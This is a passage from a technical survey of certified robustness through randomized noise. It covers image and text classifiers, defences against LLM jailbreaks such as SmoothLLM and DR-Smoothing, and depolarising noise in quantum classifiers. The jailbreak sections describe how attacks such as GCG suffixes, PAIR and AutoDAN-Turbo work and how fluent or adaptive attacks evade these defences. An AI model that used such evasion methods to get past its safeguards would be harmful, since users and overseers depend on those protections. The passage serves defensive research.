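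Patches are small in l0, but still too large to certify. With 1,000 pixels kept per copy, Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier could certify at most 34 changed pixels, even if every copy got the same label, and a 6 by 6 patch has 36. Keeping fewer pixels raises this limit but lowers accuracy, to 53% with 500 pixels. Stickers on real traffic signs, which have fooled image classifiers, cover far more of the picture than a 6 by 6 patch.

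Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, aim to certify robustness to natural variation, such as a lesion on an X-ray being slightly larger. They find the 500 training images nearest to the input and add noise only in the directions in which those images differ, with more noise where they differ more. On detecting smiles in photographs of faces, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 92%, compared with 45% for ordinary Gaussian noise.

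The comparison is uneven because the same σ means a different amount of noise in the two methods, and the network was not trained on noise, so with ordinary noise it did no better than guessing. The certificate covers only changes that lie exactly within the chosen directions, and an attacker is not restricted to those. It also assumes that the noise stays as it was for the original image, but a deployed system would look up the altered image's neighbours and use different noise. Choosing σ separately for each image has the same problem.

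A norm bound can also include changes that should alter the diagnosis. Suppose a lesion on a greyscale scan occupies 5 by 5 pixels and is darker than the surrounding tissue by 0.2. Erasing it changes the scan by an l2 distance of 1.0. If the scan has a certified radius above 1.0, the classifier provably gives the same diagnosis with and without the lesion, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases.

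## Random changes to text: the same defence for language models

The certificates so far apply to inputs that are lists of numbers, which an attacker can shift by small amounts. Text is a sequence of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads. There are no intermediate values between "refund" and "invoice", so adding Gaussian noise to a word is meaningless.

A defender could add the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, but the certificate would then cover only changes that keep the embeddings within a certain distance of the originals. Inserting one word moves every later word to a new position, which can change the whole sequence of embeddings. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaptDel* that certificates of this kind typically don't cover insertions or deletions.

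Defenders replace, mask or delete randomly chosen characters or words in the input, run the model on many copies changed this way, and take a vote over its outputs. They measure an attack by the number of edits it makes.

### Deleting words at random

RanMASK, an early method, masks words in a text the way Levine and Feizi hid pixels in an image. Its certificate covers only word replacements, because masking does not change the length of a text. If an attacker inserts a word, no masked copy of the longer text can match a masked copy of the original.

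Deletion removes this problem, because a copy that has lost the inserted word could also have come from the original. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced the idea for classifiers with two classes, and *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any number of classes.

CERT-ED deletes each word independently with probability p. Suppose an attacker replaces r words. With probability p^r, a copy loses all of them, and the original and altered texts then give the same copy. As with hidden pixels, only the remaining share of copies, 1 − p^r, can change their vote. This limits both the fall in the top class's share pA and the rise in the runner-up's share pB, so the label is safe if

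pA − pB > 2 × (1 − p^r)

Solving for r gives the certified number of edits:

r = log(1 − (pA − pB)/2) / log(p), rounded down

Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula covers any mixture of replacements, insertions and deletions.

For example, a spam filter might delete 90% of the words from each copy of an email and label 98% of the copies "spam". The formula gives log(0.52)/log(0.9) = 6.2, so the label is safe against 6 edits. Those edits can shift at most 46.9% of the votes (1 − 0.9^6), which leaves "spam" ahead by 51.1% to 48.9%.

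The certificate is larger if the defender knows that the attacker can only insert words. In the same example, it covers 30 insertions. At least 4.2% of the copies of the received email have lost all 30 inserted words, which makes them copies of the original. Only 2% of all copies have another label, so most of those 4.2% are still labelled "spam".

The deletion rate also limits how many edits the guarantee can cover, because p^r must stay above one half even when the vote is unanimous. At a rate of 90%, the limit is 6 edits. The table compares this limit with the results of Huang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on texts with deleted words.

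| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, with deletion | Median certified edits | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
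| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

The average email keeps only 23 of its 228 words, but the spam filter loses almost no accuracy, presumably because signs of spam appear throughout the text. Accuracy falls most on film reviews, because a single "not" can reverse a judgement. Each certificate takes 4,000 runs of the model.

Longer texts tolerate more deletion, so AdaptDel sets the deletion rate by length. For images, letting the input determine the noise level invalidated the proof. AdaptDel avoids this problem because r edits change the length by at most r words, so the defender can list every deletion rate an altered text could receive and check each one.

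The reported gain is up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts a median certificate covers. In the CERT-ED results, each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by almost ten million, so this gain corresponds to only four or five more edits.

### SmoothLLM and its fragile suffixes

Chatbots return free text, so there is no fixed set of classes to vote on. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead votes on a judgement about the response. It is designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The defence has four steps.

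1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes q% of the characters in each.
2. It runs the language model on every copy.
3. A judge, such as a keyword search or another model, decides whether each response is harmful.
4. It takes the majority verdict and returns one of the responses that agree with it.

This defence was designed mainly to stop attacks such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which appends an optimised and mostly meaningless string of characters to the harmful request. Changing a tenth of the characters in this string usually makes the attack fail.

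The guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix is k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. The defender can then calculate the probability α that a single copy defeats the attack, which is the chance that at least k of the random changes fall within the suffix. A vote over N copies defeats the attack with probability

P(at least N/2 of the N copies defeat it), where each copy does so with probability α

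In the tests on Llama 2, an open model from 2023, prompts averaged 168 characters, of which 95 were in the suffix. With q = 10%, SmoothLLM replaces 16 characters per copy, about 9 of them in the suffix. Voting over ten copies makes the more common outcome even more likely. If k is 8, 78% of copies defeat the attack, and the vote defeats it 99% of the time. If k is 12, only 9% of copies defeat the attack, and the vote defeats it about one time in a thousand.

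Unlike the certificates for images or for edited text, the SmoothLLM guarantee holds only for fragile attacks, and an attacker can look for one that isn't fragile.

GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, another open model from 2023, and 51% of the time on Llama 2. With character swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. With only two copies, it reduced them to 14% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

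The changes also made the models less useful. Changing 5% of characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues report that they could avoid such losses on another benchmark by answering the unaltered prompt whenever most of the altered copies got harmless responses. As they describe it, this rule would undo the defence, because a fragile attack fails on the altered copies and the model would then answer the original prompt, where the attack still works.

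### Attacks written in ordinary language

PAIR is another jailbreak method, in which one language model writes fluent prompts to attack another and keeps revising them. SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

A fluent attack prompt works through its meaning, for example by telling a cover story that makes the request seem legitimate. A language model can follow the story even if it contains typing errors, so the attack may not fail at any small k. Noise strong enough to hide the story would also make ordinary requests unreadable.

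Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna. As they changed more characters, the success rate of the attacks fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with character swaps, their fitted curve is

success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which levels off at 1.3%. They replace the old assumption with a milder one, that once k characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. The curve supports ε = 5% at k = 6. PAIR needs a larger k for the same ε.

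Their guarantee still depends on which attacks they measured. It also treats an average as if it held for every attack. The calculation assumes that each sufficiently changed copy of any attack has at least a 95% chance of failing, so a vote among the copies stops nearly all attacks. But an average success rate of 5% could also mean that one attack in twenty works on every copy, and taking more copies would not stop that attack.

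### Rewriting and masking

Later defences are designed to disturb the attack while keeping the request readable. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth, which makes changes that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, instead of adding random typing errors. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change in DR-Smoothing. This method first damages each copy of the request at random and then repairs it by correcting, summarising or paraphrasing the text, much as a denoiser cleans a noisy image before classification. If most copies get an answer rather than a refusal, the model answers the original question; otherwise it refuses.

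The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The attack columns show the share of attacks that succeeded. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. The last column is accuracy on an instruction-following test.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | PAIR aimed at the defence | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | – | 60% | 61.6% |
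| Filter for unnatural text | 0% | 32% | 32% | 60% | 61.0% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 28% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 16% | 46% | 56.2% |
| DR-Smoothing | 1.0% | 10% | 12% | 38% | 58.0% |

SmoothLLM halved the model's ability to follow instructions and did little to stop AutoDAN-Turbo. DR-Smoothing kept most of that ability, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded 38% of the time. Erase-and-check, which removes parts of a prompt and inspects what is left, stopped more of the fluent attacks but reduced helpfulness much more. With ten copies, DR-Smoothing took 7.7 seconds per prompt, while the undefended model took 0.7 seconds. With two copies, it took 1.6 seconds and stopped GCG almost as well.

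The "guaranteed" in the paper's title refers to the vote. Lin and colleagues show that if a single copy leads to a refusal often enough, a majority of N copies will almost certainly do so too. For the vote to be 95% reliable with ten copies, their bound requires a refusal rate of 89% per copy, although an exact calculation shows that 70% is enough. Neither calculation shows whether a given attack leaves the refusal rate that high. They link the rate to the amount of noise through another assumption about the attack, that the rate rises at least in proportion to the noise.

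Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, aim for a real certificate. They hide random tokens of the user's prompt, leave the system's own instructions intact, and fine-tune Llama-3-8B to judge prompts from what remains. With 70% of the tokens kept, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 3.5%. Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 96.5% to 94.1%, but to 74.3% with SmoothLLM. The time per prompt rose from 0.85 to 1.95 seconds.

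The certificate does not hold at that setting. If every copy keeps 70% of the tokens, a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, enough to change the majority vote if the model reacts to it. The error is in the published theorem, which requires a lead of more than 1 − 2ρ, where ρ is the share of copies without any changed token, but its proof gives 2 − 2ρ. Under the correct condition, the method can certify something only if it keeps fewer than half of the tokens. The error does not affect the measured attack rates.

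Even a correct certificate for a few edits would not cover most jailbreaks. A GCG suffix adds dozens of characters to a request, and PAIR rewrites the whole prompt.

There is little evidence about adaptive attackers. Robey and colleagues optimised suffixes against a simplified, differentiable version of SmoothLLM and found them no stronger than ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues adapted only the PAIR attack, and its success rate against SmoothLLM on Vicuna rose from 52% to 60%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt. Uncertified noise defences for images also did well until attackers averaged over the noise, so these success rates are best read as lower limits on what a determined attacker could achieve. Attacks whose meaning survives the random changes are the most likely to succeed.

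### Noise on the image that accompanies a prompt

Models that read both pictures and text give attackers a continuous input, the image, and Gaussian noise works there as before. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, defend against altered images that make a model comply with a harmful request. They keep the text fixed, add noise to the image and use a second model to classify each response as harmful or harmless. This reduces the responses to two classes, so the tight Gaussian certificate applies to changes in the image. The same approach could cover a robot that chooses from a fixed list of commands.

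The judge can make mistakes. If it errs with the same probability ε in both directions and calls a share q of the responses harmless, the true share is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

For q = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues conclude that a defender who doesn't know ε can safely use q in place of p, because p is at least as large as q whenever q is above one half. This fails if the judge's errors are one-sided. Suppose 40% of responses are harmless, and the judge recognises all of these but also passes a fifth of the harmful ones. It then calls 52% of responses harmless, although 60% are harmful. The certificate guarantees that the judge's verdict is stable, but the response may still be unsafe.

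They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, with σ = 0.5. Because the noisy copies can run in parallel, processing up to about 50 took 1.6 seconds on four data-centre GPUs, while 100 took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. With 100 copies, the average certified radius was about 60% of its value with 1,000 copies and half of its value with 10,000. For some prompts the method certified nothing, because the model gave mostly harmful responses even to the noisy images. The guarantee does not cover attacks that change the text.

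### Noise on the features an attacker controls

Some language models classify numerical records that have been converted to text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* uses two models with 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, to classify network traffic from a written description. The defence adds noise to the numbers before they become text, and only to features an attacker controls directly. On the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, it adds noise to 14 of 25 features, including packet sizes but not the server's replies.

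Training on noise mattered most. At an l2 radius of 0.05 on this dataset, it raised certified accuracy from 21% to 76% for Llama 3 and from 14% to 68% for Qwen3. At a radius of 0.187, which covers a change of 0.05 to each of the 14 features at once, the noise-trained models reached 69% and 55%, respectively. Each certificate required 200 runs.

Restricting the noise to the 14 features had a less certain effect. The largest reported gain is 72 points, from 4% with noise on all features to 76%, but the model in that comparison had trained only on noise in the 14 features. Compared with a model trained on noise in all features, the gain was 19 points for Llama 3 and 4 points for Qwen3. On a second dataset, HIKARI-2021, Llama 3 did better with noise on all features (99%) than with restricted noise (82%).

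In another test, across three datasets, adding noise to random sets of features gave an average certified accuracy of 72%, compared with 70% for the same number of features controlled by the attacker. But the certificates for random sets leave out some features the attacker controls, so the argument for restricting noise to the attacker's features depends on which changes the certificates cover.

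The guarantee also requires every other feature to stay the same. An attacker who sends larger packets will often change the overall flow rate too. The study classes such features as indirectly controllable and adds no noise to them, so the guarantee does not cover an attack that changes them.

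## Depolarising noise in quantum classifiers: the argument that it protects

The defences described so far run on ordinary computers, so the defender has to generate the noise. Present-day quantum hardware already adds noise to the computation, and Du and colleagues proposed using it as a defence. They extended the PixelDP argument to quantum states and derived a certificate that grows with the noise.

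### States, measurements and distance

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Two numbers called amplitudes describe its state, and their squared sizes are the probabilities of measuring 0 and 1. A system of n qubits has d = 2^n amplitudes, one for each string of n bits, so ten qubits have 1,024.

A density matrix is a d-by-d table that can also describe a partly random state. If the amplitudes are known, each entry is the product of two of them. The completely random state has the density matrix I/d, where I is the identity matrix. Measuring all its qubits gives each of the d possible results with probability 1/d.

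A typical quantum classifier works in three stages, according to West, Tsang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning*. It encodes the data in a quantum state, passes the state through a series of gates whose settings it has learned in training, and measures the result. The score of class k is the probability of the corresponding outcome,

yₖ = Tr(Πₖ ρ)

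where ρ is the density matrix just before the measurement, Πₖ is the matrix that represents outcome k, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. A classifier with two classes often measures a single qubit and reads 0 as one class and 1 as the other.

Ordinary data can enter the state in several ways. Amplitude encoding rescales a list of numbers to length 1 and uses them directly as amplitudes, so two qubits hold four numbers. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) instead gives each pixel its own qubit, whose amplitudes are cos(πu/2) and sin(πu/2) for a pixel of brightness u.

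The size of an attack on a quantum state is usually its trace distance. For two states ρ and σ, this is

t = ½ × (sum of the absolute eigenvalues of ρ − σ)

The trace distance between two states runs from 0 if they are identical to 1 if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. *Quantum Differential Privacy* (Hirche, Rouzé and Stilck França, 2022) explains that this distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any measurement outcome. An attack that shifts the input state by a trace distance of 0.02 can therefore change a class score by at most 2 percentage points.

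The trace distance caused by a change in the data depends on the encoding. With amplitude encoding, an l2 change of length r gives a trace distance of r × √(1 − r²/4), which is never more than r. With one qubit per pixel, small changes to many pixels add up. Changing one pixel by 0.01 gives a trace distance of 0.016, but changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.01 gives 0.42.

### Why quantum classifiers have adversarial examples

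A small attack can change the label a quantum classifier assigns even if it changes the scores only slightly, because the label depends on which score is higher. For example, an input with scores of 50.1% and 49.9% can change class after a tiny attack. Liu and Wittek (2019) make this point in *Vulnerability of quantum classification to adversarial perturbations*, and experiments support it.

Lu, Duan and Deng (2020) attacked simulated quantum classifiers with standard methods from ordinary machine learning. As West and colleagues recount, a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 9s fell to zero accuracy, while the altered images stayed close to the originals. Ren and colleagues later attacked a classifier on real quantum hardware. The classifier sorted quantum states into two physical phases with 100% accuracy on clean data and 25% on adversarial examples.

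*Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) found that the most vulnerable inputs lay near the decision boundary, as they do for ordinary classifiers. In its tests, changes to the ordinary input data fooled the classifier, but changes to the rotation angles that encoded the data did not.

### The effect of high dimension

Liu and Wittek argue that the problem gets worse as quantum computers grow, because of a geometric effect called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in three dimensions, many random points lie far from the equator, but in 1,024 dimensions about 95% of them lie within 0.06 of it. The same is true of any other equator, and something similar is true of any boundary that cuts the sphere in half. A random state therefore almost always lies close to the boundary of a two-class classifier.

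Their theorem treats a random state as the result of applying a random operation U to a fixed starting state. Suppose the classifier gets a share μ of these states wrong. If at most a share R of them may have a misclassified state within the attacker's reach, then the change ε that the attacker can make to U must satisfy

ε² < (4/d) × ln(2 / (μ × (1 − R)))

Here ε is the Euclidean length of the difference between the two matrices. The permitted change shrinks as d grows, and d doubles with every added qubit.

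Liu and Wittek then convert this limit into one on states, where the permitted trace distance shrinks as 1/d. That conversion is too pessimistic because they assume that even a small change to the state requires changing U in all d dimensions, when a rotation in two of them is enough. The correct rate is 1/√d, so the permitted distance still shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits, but it halves with every two added qubits instead of every one.

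The same correction applies to their estimate of how much testing protection would require. They estimate that a user who delegates the preparation of a state must test at least d⁴ copies, up to a constant, to check that nobody has tampered with it. With the corrected rate, the number is of order d², which for ten qubits means about a million copies instead of a trillion. Testing either number of copies would cancel an exponential speed-up from using a quantum computer.

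The theorem applies only if the classifier makes some errors, as nearly every trained classifier does. It also assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all possible quantum states, but real data are not. Encoded photographs, for example, differ from random quantum states as much as photographs differ from random pixels.

Liao and colleagues therefore studied states generated smoothly from a small set of normally distributed numbers, as images are in many image generators. The upper limit on robustness for these states falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of qubits. Going from 10 to 40 qubits halves this limit, whereas the upper limit for random states falls by a factor of about 33,000. A particular classifier may be less robust than either limit.

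### What the noise does to the scores

Du and colleagues add depolarising noise, which replaces a state with the completely random state with probability p:

noisy state = p × I/d + (1 − p) × ρ

Gates leave the completely random state unchanged, because they only rotate states and this one is the same in every direction. Once the noise has replaced a state, the rest of the circuit cannot restore any information about the input. If noise of strengths p₁, p₂ and so on acts at several points, the input survives only if it escapes every time. The total strength is

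p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Twenty layers with a strength of 3.4% each have the same effect as a single layer of strength 50%, wherever the defender puts it. With K classes, every noise-free score y becomes

noisy score = p/K + (1 − p) × y

This formula requires the classes to divide the possible results equally, as they do when a two-class classifier measures one qubit.

Depolarising noise pulls all scores towards 1/K but keeps them in the same order. The noisy classifier therefore gives every input the same label as the noise-free one, provided the defender knows the scores exactly. Gaussian noise added to an image can change the order of the scores, which is why smoothing usually requires a model trained on noise.

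The noise must also act on all the qubits together for its position in the circuit not to matter. Hardware noise often acts on one or two qubits at a time, and then its position matters. For example, noise on an unmeasured qubit at the end of the circuit does not affect the scores.

Depolarising noise requires the defender to run the classifier more times. It shrinks the gap between the scores by a factor of 1 − p, so the number of runs needed to tell which score is higher grows as 1/(1 − p)². Du and colleagues' formula underestimates this number. For a noise-free score of 58.9% at p = 0.5, it gives 58 runs for 95% reliability, but a vote over 58 runs would return the right label only about three times in four, and reaching 95% would take about 340 runs.

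### From noise to a certificate

Du and colleagues next show that the noisy classifier satisfies a quantum version of differential privacy, which Li Zhou and Mingsheng Ying introduced in 2017. It uses the usual inequality, but replaces neighbouring databases with two quantum states within a trace distance t of each other. Du and colleagues set δ to zero, so no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely for one state as for the other.

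For a classifier that measures one qubit, the proof takes two steps. Without noise, an attack of size t changes a score by at most t, and the noise reduces this to (1 − p) × t. The noise also gives each class a score of at least p/2, whatever the input. The ratio between a class's scores on the two states is therefore at most

1 + (1 − p) × t / (p/2)

If the classifier measures a system of D dimensions, the lowest possible probability of a single result is p/D instead of p/2, and the general formula is

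ε = ln(1 + D × (1 − p) × t / p)

More noise lowers ε by shrinking the attacker's effect and raising the minimum score. Without noise, there is no minimum score, and the formula gives no finite ε.

The last step is PixelDP's condition with δ = 0. The label is safe against every attack up to size t if the top noisy score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. Writing B for the ratio of the two noisy scores and solving for t gives a certified trace distance of

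t = (√B − 1) × p / (D × (1 − p))

The table applies this to a two-class input with a noise-free score of 58.9%. The last column gives roughly how many runs a vote needs to return the right label 95% of the time.

| Noise p | Noisy score | Ratio B | Certified trace distance | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.0% | 1.38 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 1.20 | 0.047 | 340 |
| 0.8 | 51.8% | 1.07 | 0.073 | 2,100 |

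The certificate grows with p even though the scores move closer together. Certifying the label takes more runs than predicting it, because the defender has to measure the ratio of the scores and not just find which is highest.

Flipping the measured qubit with probability q gives exactly the same scores and the same ε as depolarising noise of strength 2q, so it provides the same guarantee. Phase errors, another common fault in quantum hardware, provide no guarantee if they occur just before the measurement, because they then do not affect the scores.

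For a classifier that measures one qubit, D is 2 however many qubits hold the data, so ε doesn't depend on the dimension of the input. Du and colleagues address the apparent conflict with Liu and Wittek by pointing out that their own certificate covers only inputs whose scores are far enough apart, while Liu and Wittek's result averages over all states. The certificate is weak on random states. A typical random state of ten qubits has scores of about 51.6% and 48.4%, and at p = 0.5 its certified trace distance is only 0.008. This distance shrinks further with more qubits.

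### The claimed advantage over classical noise

Du and colleagues see the simplicity of ε as a possible advantage of quantum classifiers. PixelDP requires the sensitivity of the layers before the noise, which depends on the model's weights, whereas the quantum formula uses only p, t and D.

Their example is a classifier that compares an input with its training examples through a polynomial of degree m. When Laplace noise is added to the classifier's output, the classical bound on the certified l2 distance is proportional to 1/m. They state that the bound for a quantum circuit computing the same scores does not depend on m.

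They also describe a company that sells quantum classifiers as black boxes to clients facing attacks of different sizes. Each client could add enough depolarising noise to get the certificate it needs, and the company would not have to reveal anything.

This comparison understates what classical methods can do. When noise is added to the image itself, neither PixelDP's certificate nor the Gaussian one of Cohen and colleagues requires knowledge of the model's weights, so a client could also certify a classical black box. However, the noise might change the label and would probably reduce accuracy unless the client put a denoiser in front of the model. Depolarising noise only requires more runs because it never changes a label, but for the same reason it is doubtful that it adds any robustness.

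The polynomial example also leaves out how many copies of the data the encoding needs. The probabilities of a quantum measurement are quadratic in the amplitudes, so a circuit given one amplitude-encoded copy of the data cannot compute a polynomial of degree higher than 2. For degree m it needs at least m/2 copies. If two states are close together, c copies of each are about √c times as far apart in trace distance as single copies. The same certificate in trace distance therefore covers a smaller change to the data as m rises, so the degree still matters, through the encoding instead of through ε.

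In the 2020 preprint, Du and colleagues wrote that their result demonstrated a security advantage for both quantum and classical data. In the published version, they call the advantage for classical data "potential" and concede that they cannot prove an advantage over classical methods in general. They make a separate case for inputs that are quantum states from the start, such as those from a quantum sensor or network, to which a defender cannot add pixel noise.

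Later surveys have been less cautious. *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) still describes the model-independent bound as a significant quantum advantage. *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) states that the noise in current devices can make classifiers naturally resilient to attackers. Hirche and colleagues give some support for using existing noise by showing that a noisy circuit can reach differential privacy well before the noise makes long computations impossible. Newer designs combine the two kinds of noise. *QUPID* (2026), which detects anomalies in power grids, adds classical noise to depolarising noise, and *Guaranteeing Privacy in Hybrid Quantum Learning through Theoretical Mechanisms* (2026) tests a partly quantum model in the style of PixelDP.

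### Classifiers that measure every qubit

The bound does depend on dimension for quantum kernel classifiers, which Du and colleagues also discuss. These classifiers measure every qubit and assign class 0 if the probability of measuring all zeros is above one half, so D is the full dimension 2^n. With ten qubits and p = 0.5, e^ε is 1 + 1,024 × t, so an attack of trace distance 0.001 doubles the permitted ratio. Even if the top noisy score were three times the other, the certified trace distance would be only 0.0007.

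The noise also stops preserving the label. "All zeros" is one of 1,024 results, so the completely random state gives it a probability of 1/1,024 and not one half. The noisy score of class 0 is

p/1,024 + (1 − p) × y

At p = 0.5, a noise-free score of 80% for class 0 drops to 40%, and the input changes class. Only inputs with a noise-free score above 99.9% stay in class 0. Du and colleagues miss this effect because they use the formula with p/K for all their classifiers. A defender could move the threshold to compensate, but the large D would remain.

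### The test on iris flowers

The experiment simulated a small classifier on an ordinary computer. The Iris dataset contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Du and colleagues dropped one species, which left 100 flowers, then set the fourth measurement to zero and encoded the other three in the amplitudes of two qubits. They trained a circuit with 24 adjustable parameters on 60 flowers and tested it on the other 40. After 15 passes through the training data, the circuit classified all 40 correctly. This is unsurprising because a flat boundary separates the two species perfectly.

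The researchers then took one test flower with a noise-free score of 58.92% and attacked it with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method. The table assumes that the scores are known exactly. The label is certified if the ratio B exceeds e^(2ε).

| Noise p | Attack size t | Ratio B | e^(2ε) | Certified | Score before attack | Score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 1.08 | yes | 54.46% | 52.96% |
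| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.85 | no | 58.04% | 57.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.96 | no | 54.46% | 49.42% |

The certified label survived, and the larger attack changed the label. At p = 0.1 the label survived without a certificate, as the theory allows. (The paper lists 1.04, 1.36 and 1.40 as values of ε. They are values of e^ε, and the comparison with B uses them correctly.)

The attack in the first row was larger than its stated size. A trace distance of 0.02 can lower a noisy score by at most 1 point at p = 0.5, but this score fell by 1.5 points. This is probably because the attack can move each of the four input values by up to t, which allows an l2 length of up to 2t. The test was therefore slightly harder than intended, and its result agrees with the certificate. Still, three attacks on one flower show little about how the defence performs in general.

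Du and colleagues repeated the first setting with scores estimated from a finite number of runs.

| Runs | Estimated score before attack | Ratio B | Estimated score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.5% | 1.06 | 44.32% (wrong label) |
| 500 | 52.9% | 1.12 | 55.80% |
| 5,000 | 55.2% | 1.23 | 53.88% |

They conclude that 5,000 runs are enough for a certificate. The ratio for 500 runs also exceeds 1.08, but these ratios leave out the margin of error that their theorem requires. They set the margin to 0.95, which is impossible for a probability near one half and looks like a confidence level. With the correct margins for 95% confidence, the ratio is 1.14 for 5,000 runs and 0.88 for 500, so their conclusion holds. The wrong label after 50 runs does not mean that the attack worked, because a vote over 50 runs goes wrong about one time in three if the true score is 52.96%.

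A larger simulation used 400 artificial examples with 20 features each, encoded in ten qubits. A circuit with 60 parameters reached a test accuracy above 98%. For three of the examples, Du and colleagues plotted how the certified distance grows with the noise, but they reported no attacks on this classifier.

The researchers attacked the iris classifier across the whole test set, with 300 runs per flower and attacks of l2 size up to 0.7. At an attack size of 0.4, the classifier without noise got every flower wrong, while those with noise levels p = 0.5 and p = 0.8 still got some right. At an attack size of 0.5, only the classifier with p = 0.8 did. The researchers took this as evidence that more noise makes the classifier more robust.

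Sampling error could produce the same pattern. Suppose an attack has lowered the noise-free score of the correct class to 45%, so the classifier's label would be wrong if there were no sampling error. Without added noise, a vote over 300 runs still returns the correct class about 4% of the time. At p = 0.8 the noisy score is 49%, close enough to 50% that the vote returns the correct class about 36% of the time. The noisy classifiers may therefore have got some of the flowers right by chance, and the attacker could remove most of these correct answers by repeating the query.

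## Does depolarising noise add robustness, or only a bound?

Du and colleagues prove that depolarising noise never changes which class has the highest score, provided the defender knows the scores exactly. This lemma undermines the conclusion they draw from their certificate. If the classifier gives every input the same label with and without noise, any attack that fools one version also fools the other, and the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is the same for both.

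In their theorem, more noise extends the distance that the proof covers without changing the distance at which an attack succeeds. The proof ends by applying the lemma again to show that the certificate also holds for the noise-free scores. At p = 0.8, the certificate covers the iris flower from their test up to a trace distance of 0.073. The flower is therefore also safe up to 0.073 at p = 0, so the defender can switch the noise off.

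With Gaussian smoothing, unlike depolarising noise, a vote over noisy copies of an image can return a different label from the one the network f gives the clean image. The smoothed classifier g therefore has its own adversarial examples, which may be further from the clean image than those of f.

### When the noise can change a label

The lemma requires the classes to divide the possible measurement results equally, so it does not cover the classifiers described above that assign class 0 only to the result "all zeros".

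It also requires noise that acts on the whole state at once, because noise on single qubits shrinks some parts of a score more than others. Under one layer of depolarising noise of strength p on every qubit, a part of the score that depends jointly on w qubits is multiplied by (1 − p)^w (Filardo, 2026, *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation*).

Suppose the score of class 0 minus the score of class 1 has two parts, +0.3 from a single qubit and −0.4 from the correlation between two qubits. The total is −0.1, so the classifier predicts class 1. Depolarising noise with p = 0.5 on each qubit shrinks the parts to +0.15 and −0.10. The total becomes +0.05, and the prediction changes to class 0. The noisy classifier is a different function, which may be more or less robust than the original. Neither the lemma nor the certificate of Du and colleagues covers this case, because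 both assume noise on the whole state.

### Classification as a test between two states

A quantum classifier can have a robustness certificate without any added noise. In *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing*, Weber, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived the best possible certificate from a quantum version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The classical lemma was used to derive the exact certified radius for Gaussian smoothing.

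A hypothetical tester receives either the original state or the altered one and must measure it to decide which it is. The tester can err by rejecting the original or by accepting the altered state as the original. For any fixed rate of the first error, quantum theory sets a minimum rate for the second.

Any classifier can serve as such a test if the original label is read as "this is the original state". If that label scores 90% on the original state, the test wrongly rejects the original 10% of the time. The label's score on the altered state is the rate at which the test mistakes that state for the original. So if every test that wrongly rejects the original 10% of the time also accepts the altered state more than 50% of the time, the label's score must stay above 50% after the attack, whatever circuit the classifier uses.

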